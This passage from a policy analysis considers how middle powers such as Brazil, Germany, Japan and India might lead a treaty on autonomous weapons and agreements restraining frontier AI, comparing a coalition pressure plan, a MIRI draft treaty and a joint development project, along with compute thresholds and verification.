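The Assembly would probably approve a conference if the treaty's supporters held together. The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November, or were at least open to one, would outvote any likely opposition, since abstentions do not count. Even if the vote required a two-thirds majority, opponents would need 50 votes to defeat it. Only five states voted against the much milder resolution of October 2026. But several of the 98 might abstain if the United States asked them to, since they would now be voting on whether to hold a conference rather than giving their view on the idea of a treaty.

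A conference under the Assembly is open to every state, so India, Russia and the United States could attend and argue for weaker language, but they could not veto the text. They could also boycott the conference, as the nuclear powers did in 2017. Organisers could control an invitation-only conference more easily by asking governments to accept the goal of a binding ban before taking part. But they would have to pay for the conference, and critics would say that a self-selected group had written the rules. Brazil made a similar complaint about the cluster munitions treaty, so it would probably prefer the Assembly.

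The 2013 precedent offers a third possibility. If the CCW's experts produce a strong text and one or two states block it in 2028, its supporters could take it to the Assembly within days. The text would have benefited from two more years of drafting by all the main military powers. Going to the Assembly would not help if Russia and the United States had already weakened the text, as they did with the elements of September 2026.

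The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year could lead a separate process. Four of them, Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Mexico, sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with Nigeria and the Philippines (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Five of these nine states, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Nigeria, led the push for the nuclear ban together with South Africa. They know how to get a treaty through the General Assembly, but the nuclear-armed states ignored the ban.

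At the New York forum, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said that rules had to assure states that "restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests". The five European states decided that the landmine treaty could not give them that assurance.

### How broad the ban should be

The founders would have to choose between a strict treaty and a large one. Stop Killer Robots wants governments to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and says that governments that value international law must go ahead even if others refuse. This ban would address the campaign's main ethical objection, which is to machines deciding to kill a person, but it would also affect weapons that European armies may soon want.

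A narrow treaty would ban only weapons that no human commands, and regulate the rest. Germany, and perhaps Japan, could accept that. But members would give up little, as Barrett's model predicts for a treaty that many states join without penalties.

Three clauses would strongly influence membership. Germany and Japan would almost certainly want permission to fight alongside non-members that use autonomous weapons, as the cluster munition treaty allows for those weapons. A simple threshold of 40 or 50 ratifications would prevent outsiders from delaying the treaty's entry into force. The founders would also have to decide whether to restrict trade with non-members.

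The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to stop exporting certain chemicals to non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a practical reason to join. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise refuse to sell non-members the weapons, specialised parts and targeting software.

Such penalties would have some effect on medium-sized countries that buy arms from Europe, but little on the great powers. The United States and Russia make their own weapons, and Chinese companies supply most of the motors, batteries and cameras in small drones. China could therefore do more to penalise outsiders than any likely member could. Many of these parts are also ordinary commercial goods. Sony of Japan makes about half of the world's image sensors by value, but most go into phones, so Japan could hardly stop selling them to enforce a weapons treaty.

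### Who would probably join

About three-fifths of the states that voted for the nuclear ban have joined it, and about three-quarters of those that voted for the Arms Trade Treaty have joined that treaty. If the same shares of the 98 states open to negotiations joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would have roughly 60 to 75 members after a decade. This rough estimate could be too high, since being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than voting for a finished text, or too low if the text were narrow and Germany brought other European states with it.

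The first members would probably be Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and many countries in Latin America, Africa and the Pacific. Belgium, a NATO member, might also join early, since it was one of the first countries to ban landmines. France and Italy would be harder to persuade.

Poland, Finland, the Baltic states and Ukraine would probably stay out of such a treaty while they feel threatened by Russia. Poland abstained even on the mild UN resolution of December 2025, as did China and Türkiye, a major drone exporter, according to the United Nations. China might later join a treaty with a very narrow ban, particularly if that embarrassed the United States, but its conduct on the arms trade suggests that it would first make sure it had little to give up.

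A state's public support for a treaty does not always predict whether it will join. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade and signed Brazil's statements in Geneva. But it voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and never signed it, and, like India, it has stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Pakistan is very unlikely to give up autonomous weapons while India keeps them.

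### What each of the four would add

Brazil is the most likely of the four to join and would add most during the negotiations. It has experience of leading large groups of states and can speak to governments that distrust European initiatives. Its membership would have less effect on the battlefield, because it has little to give up. However, its parliament might take years to ratify the treaty, and if Brazilian companies began exporting autonomous munitions, the government might become as cautious about the treaty as it was about banning cluster bombs.

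Germany would make the largest difference of the countries that might realistically join, because its companies are developing weapons that the treaty would regulate. If Germany signed, it would show that a NATO army can rearm under these rules, which would make it easier for the Netherlands, Italy or Spain to follow. Germany can also pay for the training, legal reviews and investigations that the treaty would need. It was one of the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024, alongside the United States and the EU.

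In the model, Germany is the most plausible fifth member, though only for Europe. It would need to believe that others would follow, because otherwise it would restrict its own drones while its allies' drones stayed unrestricted. Germany has not yet committed to a treaty even inside the CCW, so it would probably wait for the 2028 report before joining one outside it.

Unlike Germany, Japan would give the treaty a member in East Asia with an advanced electronics industry and China, Russia and North Korea as neighbours. If Japan could accept limits despite those neighbours, other countries would find it harder to claim that geography made limits impossible. Its location also means that Japan would be taking a greater risk than Germany. Japan is unlikely to join at first, but its conduct over cluster munitions suggests that it could change its mind if the text were narrow, protected joint operations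 with American forces and had already attracted several NATO members.

India would add more to such a treaty than Germany, Brazil or Japan would, but it is the least likely of the four to join. It has one of the largest armies in the world, and its ratification would make Pakistan's conceivable and limit weapons in a region where fighting has occurred. However, India wants the CCW to remain the only forum, and it has never joined an arms treaty written over the objections of the great powers. A few more supporters would not persuade India to join, because it cares about whether China and Pakistan are bound.

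### What the treaty would lack

The United States, Russia, China and India account for about 54 per cent of world military spending. Without them, the treaty would not cover most of the armies able to build autonomous weapons in large numbers. It would not apply to either side of the war in Ukraine, and its members could not inspect the programmes that worry them most.

States negotiating a treaty without the great powers would also lack some of the practical knowledge of armies that use autonomous weapons. Engineers in those armies know how jamming, software updates and swarms affect human control. Without their advice, members might write definitions that real systems soon made obsolete. A review conference every few years could correct such mistakes, but only if governments with relevant experience attended.

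Russia and the United States might cite a separate treaty as a reason to stop working in the CCW. The evidence of November 2026 suggests that the CCW talks are unlikely to produce binding limits, which would make this a smaller loss. A separate treaty should therefore be compared with a weak instrument that everyone accepts, rather than a strong treaty that includes the great powers. A weak instrument could still improve testing and training in the armies that use autonomous weapons most, which a separate treaty could not do directly.

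The treaty would still depend heavily on stigma to influence states that don't join, and stigma would be harder to create than it was for mines. A photograph can show that an army has laid an antipersonnel mine, and the victim is often a farmer or a child years after the war. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own target can say that a soldier made the decision. If members kept records of their own attacks, a state that refused to release any would at least appear to be hiding something.

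## Proposals for middle powers to lead an agreement on advanced AI

Without the United States and China, a treaty on autonomous weapons would still bind its members' armies, but a treaty on frontier AI would restrain almost nobody, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Researchers and campaigners have proposed three ways for middle powers to respond: putting economic pressure on both countries, joining an agreement that Washington and Beijing make first, or building advanced AI together so that they can bargain from a stronger position.

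Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, published a plan for economic pressure in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that starts with the United States and China. MIRI is an American group that expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. Both plans aim to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

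*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that middle powers develop frontier models jointly. No government appears to have endorsed any of the three designs.

| | Coalition plan | MIRI draft | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Middle powers with 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population | United States and China | Countries with AI talent, data and some computing power |
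| Prohibited acts | Dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | None |
| Thresholds | Red lines that members would agree | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | None |
| Monitoring | A system like the one in the MIRI draft | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews, intelligence services | None |
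| Penalties | From export controls to economic isolation; force in extreme cases | Loss of chips, sanctions; sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | None |
| Order of steps | Sign, reach the 20 per cent thresholds, restrict trade, raise the pressure | Joint declaration, exchange of information, tested limits, treaty | Pool resources, train models, negotiate |
| Role of India, Germany, Brazil and Japan | Possible founders | Members without a vote on the main decisions | Possible founders |

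### Economic pressure from a coalition

Conjecture and ControlAI consider a country that cannot win a race to superintelligence. Such a country can ally itself with the United States or China and hope that the winner will still respect its independence, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". The alliance offers no protection if the winner loses control of its AI.

Under the plan, members would accept inspections themselves. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed one of the red lines, all members would raise the penalties together, starting with stricter export controls and moving through sanctions and embargoes to complete isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group.

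The agreement would take effect only when its members accounted for at least a fifth of both world GDP and world population. Governments would therefore give up little by signing early and could see who else was willing. The penalties would apply only once enough members had joined to make them effective, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

India, Germany, Brazil and Japan have nearly a quarter of the world's people but only about 13 per cent of its GDP at market exchange rates, or 17 per cent after adjustment for local prices. Adding Britain, France and Canada would bring the group's share of GDP to just over 20 per cent. India would be much harder to replace than the others, because it almost meets the population threshold alone. Without it, the founders would need roughly the next nine or ten most populous countries outside the great powers, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

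The planners hope each new member will increase the disadvantages of staying outside, until joining becomes attractive even to a great power. If the United States joined, China would face most of the world economy alone, and the United States would be in the same position if China joined first.

However, the sanctions would hurt the members first. An Indian software company that builds on American models could lose access to them under its own government's import restrictions. The restrictions would also cover Chinese services, so the company would have to rely on domestic models or on open-weight models it had already downloaded. Brazil would also have to abandon its policy of applying only sanctions authorised by the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any sanctions against themselves.

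As a last resort under the plan, members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an armed attack, so that they could claim a right of self-defence. This is legally weak, because the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it.

Middle powers also seem unlikely to use force. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries would attack a rival's data centres, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles, to stop it from building superintelligence. That forecast concerns great powers, whereas Germany and Japan would be threatening the United States, which protects them.

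### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The MIRI draft sets much lower limits than existing laws. Its ban on training runs starts at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were each trained with four or five times the draft's 10²⁴ threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³.

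Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equally powerful hardware, would have to keep them in a registered facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small owner could not easily break the ban in secret. Members would also stop research into better general training methods, training spread over many sites and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop developers from doing more with fewer chips.

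An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China but able to admit others, would make the main decisions by consensus. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The agreement's other members could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that classifies research. They could also request a surprise inspection, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

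Under such an agreement, India, Germany, Brazil and Japan would accept more intrusion than non-nuclear states do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would have less say. JUPITER, the German supercomputer, has about 24,000 processors and could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, so it would need constant monitoring. Japanese toolmakers would need consent from both the United States and China to sell AI chipmaking equipment, even to a fellow member such as South Korea. India, which opposes international rules on technology itself, would have to accept limits on chips, training and research all at once.

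Leaving the agreement would also be difficult. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. For Japan, that would mean giving up an industry. By contrast, Finland and Poland could leave the landmine treaty after six months without having to hand anything over.

In return, the two countries with a veto would give up the most and pay the regular budget. They would also need other countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. Japan and Germany could ask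 for a seat on the council in return for their part in that control.

The draft also mentions that the United States and China could move important AI infrastructure to a third country, which would seize or destroy it if either withdrew from the agreement. Brazil would be a plausible host because of its renewable electricity and its distance from both countries, but neither seems likely to put its best chips there.

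Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe one possible path, beginning with a joint declaration by the United States and China. It would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance, while other countries could voluntarily declare their data centres and largest models. Binding limits would follow only after both sides had tested ways to verify them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the text as one example of an agreement, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

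### Developing frontier models together

Abecassis and colleagues are less worried about superintelligence than about dependence. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing access to them, and one that avoids them risks falling behind. The paper proposes that "bridge powers" share the cost of developing their own models, as European countries did with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in return. The paper names no founding states. Its contributors include K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, and three academics at German universities, but no governments.

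In October 2025, the United States had AI computing power equivalent to about 1.08 million H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, according to the paper. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money than their American rivals. They projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, which several rich countries could afford together.

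A single training run now looks even more feasible. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. JUPITER could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if it did nothing else.

But the final training run is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. The EU's commitments to AI computing, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than €20 billion, would cover a few months of spending at that rate. Some of Anthropic's spending serves paying customers, which a public project would not have at first. Much of the rest goes on experiments, and a developer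 that cannot run them will not find the methods that make training cheap.

The talent figures are also less encouraging than they look. The paper counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes everyone who comes from such a country, even a German who has worked in California for twenty years. Abecassis and colleagues believe good salaries and a worthwhile project could bring many of these researchers home, but nobody has tested this on the scale they have in mind.

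The project would not end dependence on the United States, because the processors would still be mostly American. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, agrees that a country wanting real independence has to compete at the frontier, but argues that middle powers are not set up to do so. Even Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers not to compete at the frontier and suggests they instead secure access to American AI and build the factories, robots and chips that powerful AI will need. Brookings also thinks they cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, but wants them to keep some capacity of their own.

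A similar proposal, "Airbus for AI", is informing discussions with policymakers and national laboratories, according to Public AI (2025). Such discussions are still far from a government commitment to fund it.

A joint project could help or hurt an agreement on restraint. If India, Germany, Brazil and Japan could build frontier models together, they could offer to stop in return for concessions, as West Germany did with nuclear weapons. But the project would add another competitor to a race that the other two designs are meant to end, and a government that had spent tens of billions of dollars to catch up might not want to stop.

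### How a fixed compute limit loosens

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year as training methods become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, and Scher and colleagues use three.

The table shows the effect that a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, set in December 2026, would have three years later. The last column scales up Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week.

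| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the fixed limit would permit, compared with 2026 | Limit needed to keep capability at the 2026 level | Time 16 H100 chips would need to reach that lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times as much effective training | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About 25 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | More than 7 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 11 months |

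At the fastest rate, 10²⁶ operations in December 2029 would achieve as much as 2 × 10²⁸ would have in 2026. The treaty's unchanged limit would then permit models far more capable than any that existed when governments signed.

Lowering the limit each year would solve only part of the problem, as the last column shows. The MIRI draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. If methods improved threefold a year, that exemption would stay safe for a long time. If they improved sixfold a year, someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could repeat a 2026 frontier run in less than a year without using a registered facility. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

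Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to around $200,000 in three years. This calculation is rough, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones and nobody knows whether the recent pace will last.

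The starting limit of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that limit would not have covered them. On LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. That is true, but a limit that applied to only one or two models a year would be weak.

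Anthropic no longer treats a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as sufficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June 2026 that laws for large developers start at 10²⁵. He added that governments should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. The MIRI draft starts lower, at 10²⁴, and would let the head of its technical body change the limit immediately for 30 days. The United States or China could veto any change lasting longer. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, even a 10²⁴ limit would permit the equivalent of a 2026 run of 10²⁶ after about two and a half years.

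Governments could instead limit a model's measured ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer that reached a limit would wait until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so such a limit would not loosen as methods improve. But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models gain much of their skill at science and programming. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and could no longer rely on counting chips from outside.

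### Would the coalition hold?

The plan for economic pressure assumes, among other things, that the governments involved share a view of the danger. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has warned about loss of control, but the texts that Brazil and India drafted contain almost nothing on severe risks, and Germany argued for lighter EU rules. These governments might agree to share incident reports, but to embargo the United States they would have to believe that the danger is extreme and close. One of the planners concedes that a coalition with weaker motives would break easily.

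It is also hard to tell which other countries would join. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about middle powers and AI, but little about the rules these countries have adopted for general-purpose models.

Retaliation is a more serious problem. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, since standing up to foreigners on the subject would easily win support at home. Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what their plan requires, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

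Spreading retaliation across the coalition would work only if the United States retaliated against every member alike. The United States would be more effective if it offered lower tariffs or guaranteed access to chips to the first country that left. India accepted lower American tariffs shortly before it joined Pax Silica, and Germany and Japan could lose American protection. The first version of the plan does not address such offers. The planners have since suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but these would make governments more reluctant to sign.

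The coalition would also have to form quickly. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper to the plan, argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A government that expected to reach that point within a few years might accept even complete isolation until then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

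Treaties are slow to take effect. The landmine ban was one of the fastest, and it still took 29 months from the first conference in Ottawa to entry into force. If AI methods became three to six times as efficient each year, a compute limit that governments proposed at such a conference would be 14 to 76 times looser by the time it took effect.

Finally, the coalition would have to detect when someone crossed a red line. Satellites could show its members where the largest data centres were, but not what the chips inside were doing. Research would be even harder to check, because a new training method may be known to only a few people and stored only on a company's servers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview that many people, but only if the governments concerned consented.

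A coalition of middle powers could still offer asylum and legal protection to employees who report dangerous projects, as the MIRI draft proposes for all members of its agreement. Germany or Brazil could do this without anyone's permission. These employees might provide better information than satellites, although each case would cause a dispute with the United States or China.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

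In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The plan's supporters want the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

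Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

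Amodei's plan is much weaker than the MIRI draft, which could stop frontier development for decades, but it has a better chance of becoming law because it needs a majority in Congress rather than a treaty with China. It also gives middle powers something practical to ask for. If American law required outside evaluators, Japan's AI Safety Institute or European specialists could ask to be among them, or at least to see the results for models sold in their countries.

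The American public may favour restraint more than American policy does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The paper uses game theory to question the common belief that pausing would harm a country's interests. Sceptics point to China, where the head of Alibaba announced a plan in September 2025 to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

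None of the governments of India, Germany, Brazil and Japan appears to have called for slower development of advanced AI. Takaichi came closest at the Paris meeting in November, where she called for cooperation on safety but did not commit Japan to international rules. For now, calls to slow down come mostly from people in the American AI industry and are addressed to the US government.

### The case for and against moving first

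Middle powers have good reason not to wait for the United States and China. Each great power can say that stopping would hand the lead to the other, and this may remain true until superintelligence exists. Countries without frontier developers share the danger but would gain little from the race. They have experienced negotiators and could have a treaty text ready if an accident or a new government changed opinion in Washington or Beijing. Under the coalition plan's thresholds, signing would commit them to almost nothing until many others had signed.

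India, Germany, Brazil and Japan could also remove one of the great powers' reasons for refusing an agreement. Under the MIRI estimate, a pause by the United States and China might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. If the four countries promised in advance not to host large training runs that a future American and Chinese agreement prohibited, developers would have fewer places to go. The four countries would give up little now by making this promise.

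The case against moving first is strongest when the first move is an embargo. China already lacks EUV machines and much of the best Japanese and American equipment, so new export controls would hurt the American supply chain more than the Chinese one. The United States would see its allies as helping China catch up, and it might be right. An embargo would also weaken Americans who want limits on AI, because their opponents could call any such law a concession to foreign pressure. The members would face retaliation, and they could not check whether the great powers had met their demands.

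These objections do not apply to first steps that threaten nobody. The four could declare their own data centres and large training runs, as the MIRI draft suggests for a later stage, and let one another's inspectors test their methods on JUPITER or on India's government processors. They could also sign a treaty that takes effect only when the United States and China join. These steps would not force either country to accept a limit, and would achieve little if both remained determined to race. But if a government wanted to stop, a treaty text and some trained inspectors would already be available, and the four would already have agreed not to take its place.
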